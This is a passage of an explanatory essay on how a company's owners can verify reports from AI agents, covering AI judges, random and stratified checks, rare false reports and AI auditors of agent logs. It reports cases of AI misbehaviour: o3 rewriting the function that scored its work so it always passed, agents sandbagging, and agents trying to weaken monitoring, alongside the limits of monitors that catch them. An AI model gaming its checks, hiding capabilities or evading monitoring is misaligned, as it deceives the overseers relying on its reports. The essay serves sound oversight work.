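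Using an AI judge saved the most labels when GPT-5.5 judged the small Llama 3.1 8B. Each human label was then worth 1.45 labels used without a judge. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but each label was worth only 0.25, so measuring the judge's error rates would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. The value can fall below one because Choi and colleagues used the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. The method in *PPI++* would have given the judge little weight and relied mostly on the labels.

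### Why disputed reports aren't enough

If owners with a limited budget check only the reports on which the verifiers disagree, they can miss many false reports. At P and Q, they would check 270 reports, all of them false. If they then assumed that every unanimous verdict was right, they would calculate that each verifier misses about 10% of false reports. At Q, each verifier actually misses 40%, and 501 false reports would still get through.

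Medical researchers have tried this shortcut, which they call *discrepancy analysis*. They compare a new test with an imperfect standard test, then give a third test only to patients whose first two results disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against this method because its estimates are biased. Patients whose first two results are wrong in the same way never get the third test.

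The third test may not settle the disputes either. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disputed results and with the established one in the other 31. Because the third test was also a molecular test with its own blind spots, the researchers didn't treat it as proof and left the original results unchanged. A third AI verifier that breaks a tie between two others may have blind spots too, so its verdict shouldn't be treated as proof.

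Unanimous verdicts need random checks even when the panel is large, since all nine of Kohli's judges were sometimes wrong together. The owners of Q could check all 270 disputed reports, a random 50 of the 729 that every verifier flagged, and a random 300 of the 9,001 that every verifier passed. If 17 of the 300 were false, that would suggest about 510 false reports among the 9,001. If all 270 disputed reports and all 50 of the flagged ones checked were also false, the estimated total would be about 1,509 false reports, give or take roughly 230, compared with a true total of 1,500.

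The owners must weight each group by its size, as in this calculation. How they divide the checks among the groups also matters. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated dividing 200 human checks among the groups. The typical error in the estimate of the model's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.5 points when each group got checks in proportion to its size.

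### Rare false reports

Random checks are much better at measuring a common problem than at finding a rare one. Suppose the owners check 300 random reports and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all reports were false, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the owners can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the reports are false. If there are 100,000 reports, up to about 1,000 could still be false.

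Without random selection, 300 clean checks would prove only that those 300 reports were true. A fixed program that the agents can't read or change should therefore choose the sample at random, and only after the agents have submitted their reports.

Now suppose 20 of the 100,000 reports are false, and each conceals a debt large enough to bankrupt the company. A random sample of 300 would have only about a 6% chance of including any of them. The owners would have to check about 13,900 reports for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and more than 99,700 for a 95% chance of finding all 20.

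An AI verifier can read all 100,000. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI auditors on logs of AI agents at work. The logs came from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), in which human reviewers had labelled cases of misbehaviour. The auditors included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused the task.

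When the auditors were set to flag 5% of harmless logs by mistake, the best ones caught nearly all *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats on a task. For example, every auditor flagged a case in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that scored its work so that the work always passed. The best auditors caught only about 80% of *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do. METR had suggested in its original study that sandbagging is harder to catch because it often leaves no trace in an agent's output, so an auditor needs to see the agent's reasoning.

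Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case. The numbers show why. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that AI judges found severe attempts to weaken monitoring or review in 1.9% of 4,990 real transcripts. Here is what an auditor with an 80% catch rate and 5% false alarms would do with 100,000 logs, at that rate of misbehaviour and at a much lower one:

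| | 1.9% of logs are bad | 0.1% of logs are bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad logs | 1,900 | 100 |
| Caught | 1,520 | 80 |
| Missed | 380 | 20 |
| False alarms | 4,905 | 4,995 |
| Share of flagged logs that are bad | 24% | 1.6% |

At the lower rate, people would have to read about 63 flagged logs for every bad one they found, and would still miss 20 bad logs. A stricter setting would reduce false alarms but miss more bad logs.

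The same auditor can still give a good estimate of the total. In the first column it flags 6.425% of the logs, and a standard correction gives

(6.425% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1.9%

But the estimate's accuracy depends on the error rates in the formula. If the auditor's false-alarm rate were really 5.5%, the same calculation would give 2.6% in the first column and about 0.8% in the second, nearly eight times the true figure. Hall and Thompson's conclusion about prevalence is therefore more reliable for common misbehaviour than for rare misbehaviour. Outside checks on a random sample of logs would be needed to measure the error rates accurately.

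An auditor that reads one log at a time may also miss misconduct that is visible only when several logs are compared. Stein, Brown and colleagues describe this as a weakness of existing AI judges in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. At the pump company, two delivery notes might each look normal but together show the same lorry unloading at two warehouses at the same time. AI systems that investigate many logs together can miss a lot too. When *How good are slop vestigators* tested AI investigators on a swarm of agents, the best models recovered at most 51% of the findings in a human report.

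The owners therefore can't rely on random checks or AI screening for reports that would be disastrous if false, and every one of those reports needs an outside check. For other reports, a check is worth making if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the probability that the report is false, times the loss if it is, times the share of false reports that the check catches.

Suppose a check costs £200 and catches every false report. If 1% of reports are false, the check is worth paying for on any report that could cost the company more than £20,000 if it were false. If only 20 in 100,000 are false, that threshold rises to £1 million. Finding no false reports in a sample of 300 is consistent with both rates, so cautious owners would use the £20,000 threshold.

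The cash balance, the stock that secures a bank loan and the motor's safety test would all be above the threshold, and most product descriptions would be far below it. The owners should draw up this list themselves, because if the company's agents could label a report as routine, they could exempt it from the outside check.
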